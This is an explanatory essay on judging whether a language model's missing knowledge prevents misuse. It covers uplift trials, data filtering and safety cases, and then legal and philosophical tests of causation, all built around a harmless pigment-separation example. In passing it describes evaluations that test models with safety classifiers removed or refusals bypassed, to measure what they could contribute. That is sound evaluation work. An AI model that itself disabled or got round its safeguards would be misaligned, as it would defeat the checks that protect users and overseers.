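# Testing whether a model's knowledge, or its lack of knowledge, makes a difference to misuse

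## What it means for missing knowledge to prevent misuse

Large language models are trained on very large amounts of text, and some of the knowledge they acquire could help someone do serious harm, for instance in biology, chemistry or computer security. Using a model to do such harm is misuse. Developers test their models for dangerous knowledge before release, and some filter the training data so that a model never acquires it. Finding out whether the knowledge makes a difference to misuse is a separate task, which requires working out what people would have managed to do with a model that had more of this knowledge, with one that had less, or with no model at all. The methods for this come from statistics, medicine, law and philosophy.

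These methods test the following argument: a model lacked some knowledge that a harmful task requires, and no harm followed, so the lack of knowledge prevented the harm. The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because neither premise describes what would have happened if the model had had the knowledge. The would-be attacker might have failed anyway for lack of money or skill, or there might have been no attacker.

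AI governance uses a more careful version of this reasoning in some safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes one kind, the inability argument, which concludes that a model cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting. A red team (people who play the attacker) must have identified the strategies for doing harm and devised proxy tasks that any model able to carry out those strategies could do. The red team must also be about as good at finding strategies as the real users are. The model must fail the proxy tasks even after further training aimed at them, and that training must reliably bring out what the model can do. The model must then stay incapable for as long as it is in use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on such arguments, and that the arguments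 would become less useful as models crossed capability thresholds. Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that this model will not cause the harm. It does not show whether a better-informed model would have caused it, which a developer needs to know when deciding how much to spend on keeping knowledge out.

### Two questions about one project

A harmless project makes the difference easier to see. A novice wants to separate the green and yellow pigments of a spinach leaf by letting a solvent carry them up a strip of paper. To succeed, the novice must complete four steps: find a method, including the right solvent; obtain the supplies; do the bench work; and verify the result by comparing the coloured bands with published ones. This is a school exercise, but real studies have a similar structure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports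 a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that together model one longer laboratory workflow. Some had only the internet, while others also had current language models.

Now suppose that the novice has a language model to hand, and that the model does not know which solvent works.

Uplift is the change in what people can achieve when they have the model instead of a stated alternative, called the baseline. To measure it, evaluators compare what a novice can achieve with the model and with whatever the novice would otherwise have used. To measure how much the model's missing knowledge prevents, they compare what the novice can achieve with the model alone and with the model plus the missing fact, such as the name of a solvent.

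The size of a model's uplift does not show whether a gap in its knowledge prevents misuse. The model might help a novice greatly at the bench, so that uplift is large, while the solvent missing from its knowledge makes no difference because any search engine turns it up. Or the model might add nothing to a search engine today, yet the novice might be unable to finish the project only because they can't find the solvent by searching either.

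People use the word "uplift" loosely, which adds to the confusion. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found that some organisations use it for any gain in human performance, and others specifically for help to bad actors. They also found that OpenAI had used it for the change in performance from one model version to the next, with no people involved. They point out that the word suggests improvement, whereas a treatment can have no effect or a negative one. The effect can be negative here too, since some people do worse with a model than without one.

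### One person, then two groups

A novice attempting a project on a given day has what statisticians call two potential outcomes, the result they would get with the model and the result they would get without it. If a finished project counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the model's effect on this novice is the result with it minus the result without it. The effect is 1 if the model made the project succeed, 0 if it made no difference, and −1 if it caused the failure of a project that would otherwise have succeeded.

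Nobody can do this subtraction, because the novice either had the model that day or did not. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference and described two ways around it. One is to try without the model, then with it, and assume that nothing else relevant changed between the two tries. That assumption fails for our novice, who learns a good deal about spinach and paper on the first try. The assumption is much safer for a model tested on its own, because each new session starts from the same state. Researchers can therefore ask a model the same question with and without a particular fact, which they can never do with a person.

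The other way is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on one person. Holland observed that this average effect equals the average result with the treatment minus the average result without it, and that different people can supply the two averages. A study can therefore give the model to some novices and not to others. If keen novices seek out the model, the group with the model will do better for reasons that have nothing to do with it. Random assignment addresses this problem. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the standard rules for reporting medical trials, states that randomisation done properly balances both the known and the unknown factors that bear on the result. *RefusalBench* (2025) and other tests of models alone do not have this problem because they have no human participants.

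If 50 of 1,000 novices finish with a search engine alone, and 100 of another 1,000 finish when they also have the model, the success rates are 5% and 10%. The risk difference is the second rate minus the first, which is five percentage points, or 50 extra successes per thousand people. The risk ratio is the second rate divided by the first, which is 2. (Epidemiologists use "risk" for the chance of any outcome, good or bad.) If the rates were 1% and 2%, the ratio would still be 2, but the model would add only ten successes per thousand.

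Readers who see only the ratio of two risks have to guess the risks themselves. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, showed visitors to the BBC's news site a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some read that the risk fell by 50%, others that it fell from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. When those who had read only the percentage estimated the higher risk, they were typically off by 11 in 100, while those who had seen the number typically recalled it without error. Recalling a number is easier than estimating it, which is a reason to print it. According to *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, ratios tend to vary less than absolute differences when a result is applied to a population with a different starting rate. The same guideline recommends giving both, and warns that a ratio alone can make an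 effect seem larger than it is when the outcome is rare, as we hope successful misuse is.

Measures of how much a model helps novices can be far apart, even when they come from the same dataset. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with models were 4.16 times more accurate on biology questions than people with the internet alone, and also that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. That is a rise of about 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.4, whereas multiplying 5% by 4.16 gives nearly 21%. The interval printed beside the 4.16 is for an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in the two groups and is always further from 1 than the ratio of their accuracies.

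### Enabling and incidental gaps

A model has a knowledge gap when it lacks information relevant to a harmful task. The gap is an enabling gap if an attempt at the task would have succeeded had the model supplied that information, and an incidental gap if filling it would not have changed the outcome.

Epidemiology has a ready-made scheme for this. Suzuki (2025), in *Unraveling Causality*, sorts people into four types by what happens to them with and without an exposure, a classification that *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* traces to Greenland and Robins in 1986. The names suit diseases better than projects. If the exposure is "the model supplies the missing fact", the types line up like this:

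| Result without the fact | Result with the fact | Suzuki's name | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Success | Causal | Enabling |
| Failure | Failure | Immune | Incidental |
| Success | Success | Doomed | Incidental |
| Success | Failure | Preventive | Neither: the fact spoils the attempt |

A trial can't show exactly how many novices are stopped by a gap in the model's knowledge, because no one can observe how the same person would do both with and without the missing fact. Suppose every novice gets the model, half are also told the name of the solvent, and 10% finish without the name and 15% with it. The name might enable 5% of novices to finish, while 10% would finish either way and 85% would fail either way. But the rates would be the same if the name enabled 15% to finish and misled another 10% who would have finished without it, while 75% would fail either way. The five-point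 difference is the share of novices the name enables to finish minus the share it causes to fail. A positive difference therefore proves, chance aside, that the gap stopped somebody, but a difference of zero doesn't prove that it stopped nobody unless there is good reason to think that knowing the name never hurts.

There are four ways for a gap to be incidental, and they call for different evidence.

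A user who can't get the knowledge from the model may get it elsewhere. Our novice, for example, might find the solvent on a school worksheet. The idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible, rests on this possibility. But the novice may not find or understand information just because it is online. On a test of practical virology knowledge in *LLM Novice Uplift*, people with ordinary internet access scored 0.051 on average, while people who had language models scored 0.277. Some of the answers may not be online, but the result is a reason not to call a gap in the model's knowledge incidental just because the information is public somewhere.

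Even if the novice gains the missing knowledge, another barrier may stop the attempt. For example, the novice may learn which solvent to use but be unable to buy it, or may smudge the paper every time. Filling the gap then changes how far the project gets but not the final result. Cases like this are also a problem for the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it.

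Misuse may also be absent because nobody tries. Of the possible explanations, this one most weakens arguments from a clean record, since a knowledgeable model and an ignorant one would both go a year without causing harm if no one set out to misuse them. The difference in knowledge could still enable the first person who did try. Trials do not help much here because the organisers recruit people and set them the task, so the results describe those who attempt it but don't show how many people would.

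Finally, the model may be able to work from material it is given. For example, the novice could photograph a textbook page, and the model could read the solvent off it and plan the rest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied this with models they trained from scratch on data from which they had removed text about hazardous biology. The filtered models lacked this knowledge and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the subject. Yet they did well, as did unfiltered models, when each question came with a passage containing the answer. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the passage, so the test shows that a filtered model can find a fact in a text. It does not show whether the model can assemble a procedure from a dozen difficult papers, which is harder. O'Brien and colleagues add that when a model can search for the material,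 it probably adds little, because a person could use the same search tool directly. That seems right for looking up a solvent and less obviously right when the user can find the text but can't understand it.

### Not knowing, refusing and answering wrongly

Suppose the novice asks the model for the solvent and doesn't get the right answer. The model may have refused on policy grounds, abstained because it lacked reliable information, or confidently named the wrong solvent. *RefusalBench* distinguishes these three cases and links the third, fabrication, to gaps in what a model has learned.

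A refusal and an admission of ignorance can be worded almost identically, so a tester who relies on the wording may record a refusal as a gap in knowledge. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used closely matched prompts to compare the internal states behind the two, and found that they share a commitment to refusing, which then takes a different form for each type. However, the method requires access to the model's weights, and the evidence comes from single questions in a controlled set.

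The right comparison depends on which of the three happened. If the model lacks the knowledge, a restoration test supplies it and checks whether the outcome changes. If the model has the knowledge but refuses, it should instead be compared with the same model after someone has disabled or bypassed the refusal. The organisers of the mid-2025 laboratory trial partly did this by using models without safety classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Their results are therefore better evidence of what the models could contribute than of what a fully guarded product would have allowed.

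A test that compares right answers with wrong ones needs a third condition, in which the model admits it doesn't know, because a wrong answer can leave the user worse off than no answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI-generated persona made up answers to unanswerable questions 52% of the time, and users accepted the made-up answer in more than half of those cases. Suppose 10% of novices finish a task when the model admits ignorance, 4% when it names the wrong solvent, and 15% when it names the right one. The difference between the right and wrong answers is 11 percentage points, of which six come from not being misled and five from the knowledge itself.

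O'Brien and colleagues found no compelling evidence that teaching a model falsehoods on purpose, which a developer might consider because of those six points, improved on filtering alone. They mixed corrupted biology documents into the later stage of training, and the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology often went up. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well on the test.

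## The but-for test when several barriers are present

Courts usually use the but-for test to decide whether one thing caused another. Philosophers call the relation behind the test counterfactual dependence. *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock, 2007) defines one event as depending on another if it would not have occurred had the other not occurred. The philosopher David Lewis, who built a theory of causation on this relation in 1973, judged such claims by considering the possible situations most like the actual one except that the supposed cause is missing. Suppose a model did not know which solvent our novice needed. To apply the test, we imagine that the model had known, change as little else as possible, and work out whether the novice would have finished.

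The standard English example is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1968). In 1966, three night-watchmen went to a hospital's emergency department and told a nurse that they had been vomiting since drinking some tea. The doctor on duty did not see them, but told the nurse by telephone to send them home and advise them to contact their family doctors. One of them, Mr Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later, and his widow sued. The judge found that the hospital had breached its duty of care but was not liable, because there was little or no chance that Mr Barnett would have received the antidote in time even if the hospital had admitted him.

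Treatment would not have changed the outcome, so its absence was incidental, just as a knowledge gap can be. Evidence about arsenic and its antidote settled the case, and no amount of evidence about the doctor's conduct could have replaced it.

### Two things missing at once

Suppose that the novice needs three things: knowledge of the right solvent, the supplies, and enough skill to do the bench work and check the result. As an equation:

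success = knowledge AND supplies AND skill

Each of the three is either present or missing, which gives eight combinations.

| Knowledge | Supplies | Skill | Result | Single change that would bring success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Present | Success | None needed |
| Missing | Present | Present | Failure | Supply the knowledge |
| Present | Missing | Present | Failure | Provide the supplies |
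| Present | Present | Missing | Failure | Teach the skill |
| Missing | Missing | Present | Failure | None |
| Missing | Present | Missing | Failure | None |
| Present | Missing | Missing | Failure | None |
| Missing | Missing | Missing | Failure | None |

If a novice lacks only the knowledge, that lack is a but-for cause of the failure. If the novice lacks the supplies too, neither lack is a but-for cause, because a novice who learned the solvent's name would still have no solvent, and one with a shelf full of solvents would still not know which to use. So in four of the seven failures the test identifies no but-for cause, although something stopped the novice. These failures are overdetermined, meaning that several factors are each sufficient for the outcome, so removing any one of them would not change it.

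This problem doesn't arise when the novice succeeds. In the top row of the table, each of the three things is a but-for cause, since the novice would have failed without it. The difference arises because success requires all three, while the absence of any one is enough for failure. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, makes the same contrast with a forest fire. If the forest burns only when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, both are but-for causes of the fire. If either is enough and both happen, neither is a but-for cause.

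An evaluator who tests barriers one at a time can be badly misled when several are present. Suppose novices lack both the knowledge and the supplies they need. One team gives them only the knowledge, another gives them only the supplies, and neither sees any change, so each calls the barrier it removed incidental. Each team is right that its change alone makes no difference, but if someone relies on both results to justify making both changes, all the novices succeed.

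Removing all the suspected factors together would expose the mistake. The legal scholar Richard Wright discusses this aggregate but-for test in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001). He points out that a positive result shows that at least one of the factors was a cause, but not which one. The table also implies that whether a gap is enabling or incidental depends on the other barriers currently in place. When the shop restocks, an incidental gap can become an enabling one without any change in the model.

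### When one barrier gets there first

Sometimes one factor causes an outcome that another factor would otherwise have caused, which philosophers call preemption. Suppose the model tells the novice the solvent, and a friend who was about to do the same sees this and goes home. The novice used the model's answer but would have succeeded without it, because the friend would have given the same one. The model's answer is therefore not a but-for cause of the success.

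Yablo's *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation* describes Lewis's solution, which was to count indirect dependence too. By the time the novice reads the answer, the friend has gone, so the novice's success depends on reading the answer, and the reading depends on the model. This solution works for what Lewis called early preemption, in which something cuts off the backup before it can reach the outcome. It fails for late preemption, as when the friend has already sent a note that arrives a minute after the model's answer. The novice would then have succeeded even if any one link in the chain had been missing.

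People's judgments about prevention also vary with the kind of backup. In a much-discussed example that goes back to McDermott's *Redundant causation* (1995), someone catches a ball flying towards a window, but a solid wall stands between the catcher and the window. Most people say that the catch did not prevent the window from breaking. In *Preemptive Prevention* (2000), John Collins replaced the wall with a second catcher, who would have caught the ball if the first had not. With this change, many people say that the first catcher did prevent the breakage. By the but-for test, the catch prevented the breakage in neither case, since the window would have survived without it. Collins's explanation was that it is more far-fetched to imagine the ball getting past the wall than past the second catcher.

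A knowledge gap can have either sort of backup. If no shop in the country sells the solvent, the shortage is like the wall, and few people would credit the model's ignorance with stopping the novice. If the backup is another safeguard, such as a school technician who hands out solvents only with a teacher's permission, the case is closer to the second catcher. The gap makes no difference on a day when the technician would have refused. But technicians get distracted, and if this one would refuse 95 of every 100 novices who have the missing knowledge and ask without permission, the gap makes a difference for the other five.

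The weight given to a backup should depend on how reliable it is, and its type is only a rough guide to that. A shortage can end in a week, while some safeguards are very hard to get round. An evaluator who calls a gap incidental because there is a backup should therefore estimate how often the backup holds and how long it is likely to last. A developer with two safeguards also can't justify removing both by treating each as the other's backup.

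### Wright's NESS test

In 1985 Wright proposed a different test, called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". It built on work by Hart and Honoré and by Mackie, according to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*. Under this test, a factor contributed to an outcome if it belongs to a set of conditions that all actually held, and that set was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without the factor. The factor only has to be necessary within one such set, while the but-for test requires it to be necessary given everything else that was the case.

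In the row of the table where knowledge and supplies are missing and skill is present, the missing knowledge contributed to the failure, because a set containing only that fact is enough for failure and stops being enough when the fact is removed. The missing supplies contributed for the same reason. The novice's skill did not contribute, because any set that includes it and guarantees failure still guarantees failure without it. The test therefore excludes irrelevant facts, such as Wright's example of a pink ribbon in the hair of the person who started a fire.

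The test also covers factors that are neither necessary nor sufficient alone. Wright cites *Warren v Parkhurst*, in which 26 mill owners each discharged a trivial amount of sewage into a creek and the combined stench ruined the plaintiff's land. The court held that all of them had caused the injury, although no single discharge made a difference. Information can combine in the same way. Suppose any two of three hints identify the solvent, and the novice gets one from the model, one from a worksheet and one from a friend. The novice didn't need the model's hint and couldn't have succeeded with it alone. But the model's hint and the worksheet's hint were enough together, and the worksheet's hint alone was not, so the model contributed to the success.

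Pairs of omissions, such as missing knowledge and missing supplies, are harder. In one of Wright's cases, a rental company fails to repair a car's brakes, and the driver hits a pedestrian without ever trying to brake. The court did not treat the company's failure as a cause. David Fischer, another legal scholar, objected that Wright's explanation of this result works just as well with the two omissions swapped. Wright replied that the order of events matters. The condition of the brakes has an effect only when someone presses the pedal, so the failure to press it preempts the defect. He contrasted this with a fire that two people could have prevented if each had turned off a separate switch. Neither switch depends on the other, so both omissions are causes.

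The truth table has only one row for both situations because it doesn't record order. If the novice has to know the solvent before asking for it, the empty shelf is like the unused brakes, and only the knowledge gap contributed. If the shop has run out of the paper, which the novice would have tried to buy anyway, the gap and the shortage both contributed. (Whether absences can be causes is a separate dispute.) The same reasoning seems to make the catch a cause of the window's survival even with a wall behind it, though most people deny that the catch is a cause in that case.

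Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, make a more basic objection. A ship cannot reach port because a bridge has collapsed across the river, and a second bridge further along the route has collapsed too. Wright held that only the bridge that stopped the ship caused the delay. But the second collapse, together with the ship's position, the lack of another route and the laws of nature, also guarantees that the ship won't arrive, so under the plain wording of the test it contributed as well. Wright answers that the set of conditions must be causally sufficient, meaning that every step in the process by which such a thing produces its effect actually took place. The second collapse doesn't meet this requirement because no ship ever reached that bridge to be blocked by it.

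Fumerton and Kress allow that this might work, but say it comes close to defining causation in terms of causation. That circularity is a serious fault in a definition but a smaller one in a working test, because an evaluator usually knows that a shop didn't turn away a novice who never asked for anything.

Fumerton and Kress raise two further objections. The first is that a sufficient set contains indefinitely many absences, because it has to rule out everything that might have interfered. If a railway switchman fails to prevent a collision, the test counts the fact that Bill Gates was not supervising him as a contributor. They don't think this matters much, provided nobody expects the test to pick out the important causes. The second, more serious objection is that the test assumes some set of conditions guarantees the outcome. They describe a bomb that goes off when a radioactive element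 happens to decay. Planting the bomb caused the explosion, though nothing made the explosion certain. Bench work is often like this, since even a practised novice with the right solvent sometimes smudges the strip. Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, also set such cases aside, though he thought that causation in the actual world probably requires a probabilistic analysis.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

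The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published another definition of actual cause in 2001 and an updated one in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. All three versions describe a situation by variables and by equations like the one for the novice's success. In Halpern's version of 2015, a factor or group of factors is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The factors and the outcome actually occurred.
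2. For some set of other variables, which may be empty, if we hold those variables at their actual values and change the factors, the outcome no longer occurs.
3. No smaller part of the group meets the first two conditions.

In the row where knowledge and supplies are both missing, the novice still fails if we change only the knowledge to present, because the supplies stay missing whether we hold them fixed or leave them alone. The missing knowledge alone is therefore not a cause. Changing only the supplies isn't enough either, but the novice succeeds if we change both, so the cause is the pair. Halpern calls each member "part of a cause".

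The versions of 2001 and 2005 are more permissive, because they also let us give other variables values that they did not have. We may suppose that the supplies were present. The failure then depends on the missing knowledge, which is therefore a cause in its own right, and by the same argument so are the missing supplies. (Both versions add a safeguard, which this case passes: while the knowledge is missing, the novice must still fail under the supposed change.)

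Philosophers disagree about whether each overdetermining factor is a cause or only the factors together are. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer calls the first view individualism and the second collectivism. An evaluator can accept either view as long as they name both missing things in the write-up.

The definition also deals precisely with the order of events. In Halpern's main example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the only variables are the two throws and the shattering, the children's roles are identical, so Halpern adds variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock doesn't hit it. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No fact we can hold fixed makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw.

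We can treat the empty shelf in the same way. Suppose the novice asks for the solvent only after learning its name. We add a variable for whether the shop turns the novice away, which in fact it didn't, because the novice never asked. If we hold that fixed and supply the knowledge, the novice succeeds, so the missing knowledge is now a cause on its own. The missing supplies are not, because a novice who doesn't know what to ask for fails whatever the shop stocks. This agrees with Wright's answer about the brakes, but it requires us to suppose, oddly, that the novice asks for something the shop doesn't have and isn't turned away. That may help to identify what stopped the novice, but it doesn't describe what would happen if a developer filled the knowledge gap.

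Adding a variable changed the verdict here, although the facts stayed the same. Halpern shows the same effect with the forest fire and calls it a feature, since the choice of variables reflects what we care about. It is also a risk when judging a safety claim, because two careful teams can describe the same failure with different variables and name different causes.

Critics have tested the definition mostly with stories. In one that Hitchcock adapted from Hiddleston, an assassin decides not to poison the victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the victim survives. The 2001 and 2005 versions count the antidote as a cause of the survival, because they let us suppose that the coffee was poisoned. By the same logic, a gap in a model's knowledge would count as preventing an attack that nobody attempted. The 2015 version rules this out because it doesn't let us suppose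 poison that was never there. It still counts the antidote as part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint, which Halpern finds not so unreasonable. For those who disagree, he suggests considering only situations at least as normal as the actual one. Halpern (2014) notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that judgments of what is normal are well known to affect what people call a cause.

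Livengood raised another objection, about a vote that one candidate wins by 17 to 2. Under the older versions, the two people who voted for the loser did not cause the result. But if a third candidate also runs and gets no votes, those two people become causes of the winner's victory. The 2015 version also avoids this problem.

A variant of the poisoning story is a problem for all three versions. This time the assassin does poison the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has put in the antidote. If we hold the poisoning fixed, the victim's survival depends on the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause. But without the antidote there would have been no poison, and the victim would have survived anyway. Halpern again appeals to normality, while the but-for test gives the sensible answer, that the antidote is not a cause, without that appeal. A similar problem arises when a developer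 offers a prize for breaking a safeguard. Some people try only because of the prize, so a count of the attempts that the safeguard stopped overstates the harm it prevented.

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, reports that dozens of papers try to improve on Pearl's account. He sets out twelve formal definitions of his own, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's latest. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. But he proves that every but-for cause is also a cause under all three versions, so they can differ only on factors that fail the but-for test.

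### Degrees of responsibility

On the NESS test, a knowledge gap contributes to a failure whether it was the only barrier or one of ten. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern distinguish such cases by a factor's degree of responsibility for the outcome. This degree is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor, or 0 if the factor is not a cause. In an election won 6–5, each of the winner's voters has degree 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the vote is 11–0, five other people must switch before one person's vote is decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6.

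If the knowledge is missing and no other missing thing is waiting on it, the tests give these verdicts on the knowledge gap:

| What is missing | But-for cause? | NESS contributor? | Cause in the 2001 and 2005 versions? | Cause in the 2015 version? | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Knowledge and supplies | No | Yes | Yes | Part of a cause | 1/2 |
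| Knowledge and skill | No | Yes | Yes | Part of a cause | 1/2 |
| Knowledge, supplies and skill | No | Yes | Yes | Part of a cause | 1/3 |

The degree counts changes without regard to how hard they are, so buying a bottle of solvent counts the same as learning to do bench work. The degree also depends on how finely we divide the task. For a novice who lacks only knowledge and skill, the gap's degree is 1/2. If we split skill into applying the pigment and timing the run, and the novice can do neither, the novice needs two other changes instead of one, and the degree falls to 1/3 even though the novice is the same. Degrees from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies divide the task in the same way.

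Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility over the situations someone considered possible before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and one of them, nobody knows which, has live bullets, that marksman has responsibility 1 for the death and the rest have 0, but each has blame 1/10. Such an average can be much higher than the probability of making a difference. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a novice lacks only the knowledge and that the novice lacks both knowledge and supplies. The knowledge gap has responsibility 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so the average is 0.75, but the chance that filling the gap would lead to success is only 0.5, because it would do so only in the first case.

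### Deciding whether to remove one safeguard

The repairs identify what contributed to a failure, but a developer who is considering whether to stop filtering some topic out of the training data needs to know how many more attempts would succeed. That is a but-for question about one change. Suppose that 100 skilled novices have failed, and that we know what each of them lacked:

| What they lacked | Number of novices |
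|---|---|
| Only knowledge | 20 |
| Only supplies | 30 |
| Both | 50 |

If neither shortage depends on the other, the missing knowledge contributed to 70 failures by the NESS test. Its degrees of responsibility add up to 45, with 1 for each of 20 novices and 1/2 for each of the other 50. But if the developer supplies the knowledge and nothing else changes, only 20 novices succeed. A developer who took 70 or 45 as the number of failures due to the filter would overestimate the effect of removing it.

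The law draws a similar line. In *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability*, Wright separates what contributed to an injury from limits on who has to pay for it. His earlier article explains that courts generally release a defendant who caused an injury if the defendant proves that it would have happened anyway from a cause that involved no wrongdoing. So a court that has used the NESS test to find the causes may still need to apply the but-for test before it awards damages.

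The but-for answer is reliable only if nothing else changes. If the supplies and the knowledge become available at the same time, all 100 novices succeed, twice the 50 we would get by adding the effects of the two changes made separately. If the supplies become available first, 30 novices succeed at once and the other 70 lack only the knowledge, so filling the gap then adds 70 successes instead of 20. The count of contributions is useful because it shows how much the gap would matter if the other barrier disappeared. A developer who expects the shortage to last can plan around the 20, but one who is filtering data for a model that people will still be using after the shortage ends should plan around the 70.

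## Whether an absence of help can be a cause

All of these tests treat missing knowledge as a possible cause of failure, but some philosophers think that absences can't cause anything. On their view, when a model lacks the knowledge of which solvent to use, that lack is not an event, and nothing passes from it to the novice's bench. In the argument from a clean record, the supposed cause (the model's missing knowledge) and the supposed effect (the lack of harm) are both absences.

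### Causing, explaining and quasi-causing

In *Causing and Nothingness*, Beebee (2004) denies that absences cause anything, because she takes causation to be a relation between events. Suppose Flora stops watering her neighbour's orchids and they die. On Beebee's view, Flora's failure to water them did not cause the deaths, because it was not an event. Beebee still accepts that the orchids died because Flora didn't water them. She relies on Lewis's account of explanation, on which we explain an event by giving information about its causal history, and we can do that without naming a cause. In this case, the information is that the causal history included no watering by Flora, and that if she had watered the orchids, their roots would have taken up the water and they would have lived.

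An unfinished project is not an event either, so this account does not yet cover it. *Absence Causation and a Liberal Theory of Causal Explanation* (2015) argues for extending the account to absences as effects. Anyone who follows Beebee needs an extension like this before saying that a model's lack of knowledge explains why no harm occurred.

Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, reaches a similar position from physics. He and Wesley Salmon developed a theory in which physical processes that carry a conserved quantity, such as momentum, link a cause to its effect. A thrown rock carries momentum from the thrower's hand to the window, but no such process links the absence of a throw to the window staying whole. Dowe calls the relation between those two absences quasi-causation. The absence of A quasi-caused the absence of B if neither A nor B occurred, and A would have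 caused B if it had occurred.

If A is the model naming the solvent and B is a finished project, this is almost the definition of an enabling gap. An evaluator can therefore look for quasi-causation with the same restoration test they would use if gaps were full causes. Dowe agrees that the distinction between quasi-causation and causation matters only in metaphysics. For practical purposes, keeping A from happening was a good way to keep B from happening.

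Jonathan Schaffer, who wrote the opposing chapter in the same collection, argues that many ordinary causes work by disconnection, meaning they remove something that was holding the effect back. Pulling a trigger, for example, releases a catch that was restraining a spring. If causes had to be physically connected to their effects, someone who fired a gun would not have caused the hole in the target. Dowe accepts consequences of this sort, although they conflict with much of common sense. He classes drowning someone as quasi-causation, because the water keeps oxygen away, and suspects that some of the harm from smoking works in the same way.

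Philosophers still disagree about whether absences can be causes. *Omissions and Preventions as Cases of Genuine Causation* (2005) answers Dowe by treating statements about omissions as direct causal statements about events that are described by what did not happen. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* (2024) finds no compelling reason so far to deny that absences cause things.

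### Everyone else who didn't help

Accepting absences as causes also creates a problem. Lewis accepted them, and on his view, as Baltimore (2011) explains, a gardener's failure to water a plant causes it to die, because the plant would have lived if the gardener had watered it. But the plant would also have lived if anyone else had watered it, so by the same reasoning everyone else's failure to water it was a cause too.

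McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, illustrates the problem with Barry, who promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, didn't water it either. Most people say that Barry's omission caused the death and that Carlos's didn't, yet the death depends on both in the same way. So it seems that either omissions never cause anything or they cause far more than we think. A similar problem arises when the model doesn't name the solvent for our novice, because people with no connection to the task, such as the novice's dentist, didn't name it either.

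Lewis replied that the extra causes are real but usually not worth mentioning. McGrath objects that people sincerely deny that Carlos caused the death, rather than merely leaving him out. When told that the plant would have lived if Carlos had watered it, they doubt the test rather than change their minds.

In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed that we pick out the abnormal omission as the cause. On this view, we pick out Flora's failure to water the orchids, and not the other neighbours' failure, because only she usually watered them. Beebee, following the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, points out that this can't be the whole explanation. If a man ignores his dog's eye infection and the dog goes blind, we say that his neglect caused the blindness even if he has always neglected the dog, because he ought to have acted. Beebee therefore considers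 a definition that requires the outcome to depend on the omission, and the omission to be either abnormal or a breach of a moral, legal or other norm. She thinks this definition matches ordinary speech about as well as anyone could wish.

She still rejects it as an account of what causation is. Suppose two people agree about everything that happened to the patients who took a drug, but disagree about whether the company could have foreseen a side effect. On this definition, the company's failure to warn caused the injuries by one person's standards but not by the other's. McGrath accepts that causation by omission has a normative component, but argues that the objection loses its force once we are clear about which kind of norm is involved. Such a reply is possible because not all norms are moral. An alarm clock is supposed to ring, and its failure to do so can explain why someone overslept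 even if nobody did anything wrong.

Norms would still have an odd effect on claims about misuse. Because we expect a general-purpose model to help with a school exercise but not with a weapon, a norm-based test might count not naming the solvent in the exercise as a cause of failure, but not count a missing answer about the weapon. It might do so even if supplying either answer would raise the success rate by the same amount.

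An experimenter can measure how much an absence matters by filling it and observing what follows, without relying on a norm. If hearing the name from a dentist helped as much as hearing it from the model, the experiment would find the same effect for both. The reason to test the model is that its developer can change what it knows.

### Giving information and disabling a safeguard

Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* that the word "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, which the but-for test detects. The other is production, in which one event helps to bring about another through a continuous chain of events. The two usually occur together, but not always. If the model tells the novice the solvent just before a friend would have, the answer helps produce the success, but the success doesn't depend on it. Omissions are the reverse case, because an outcome can depend on an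 omission but can't be produced by one.

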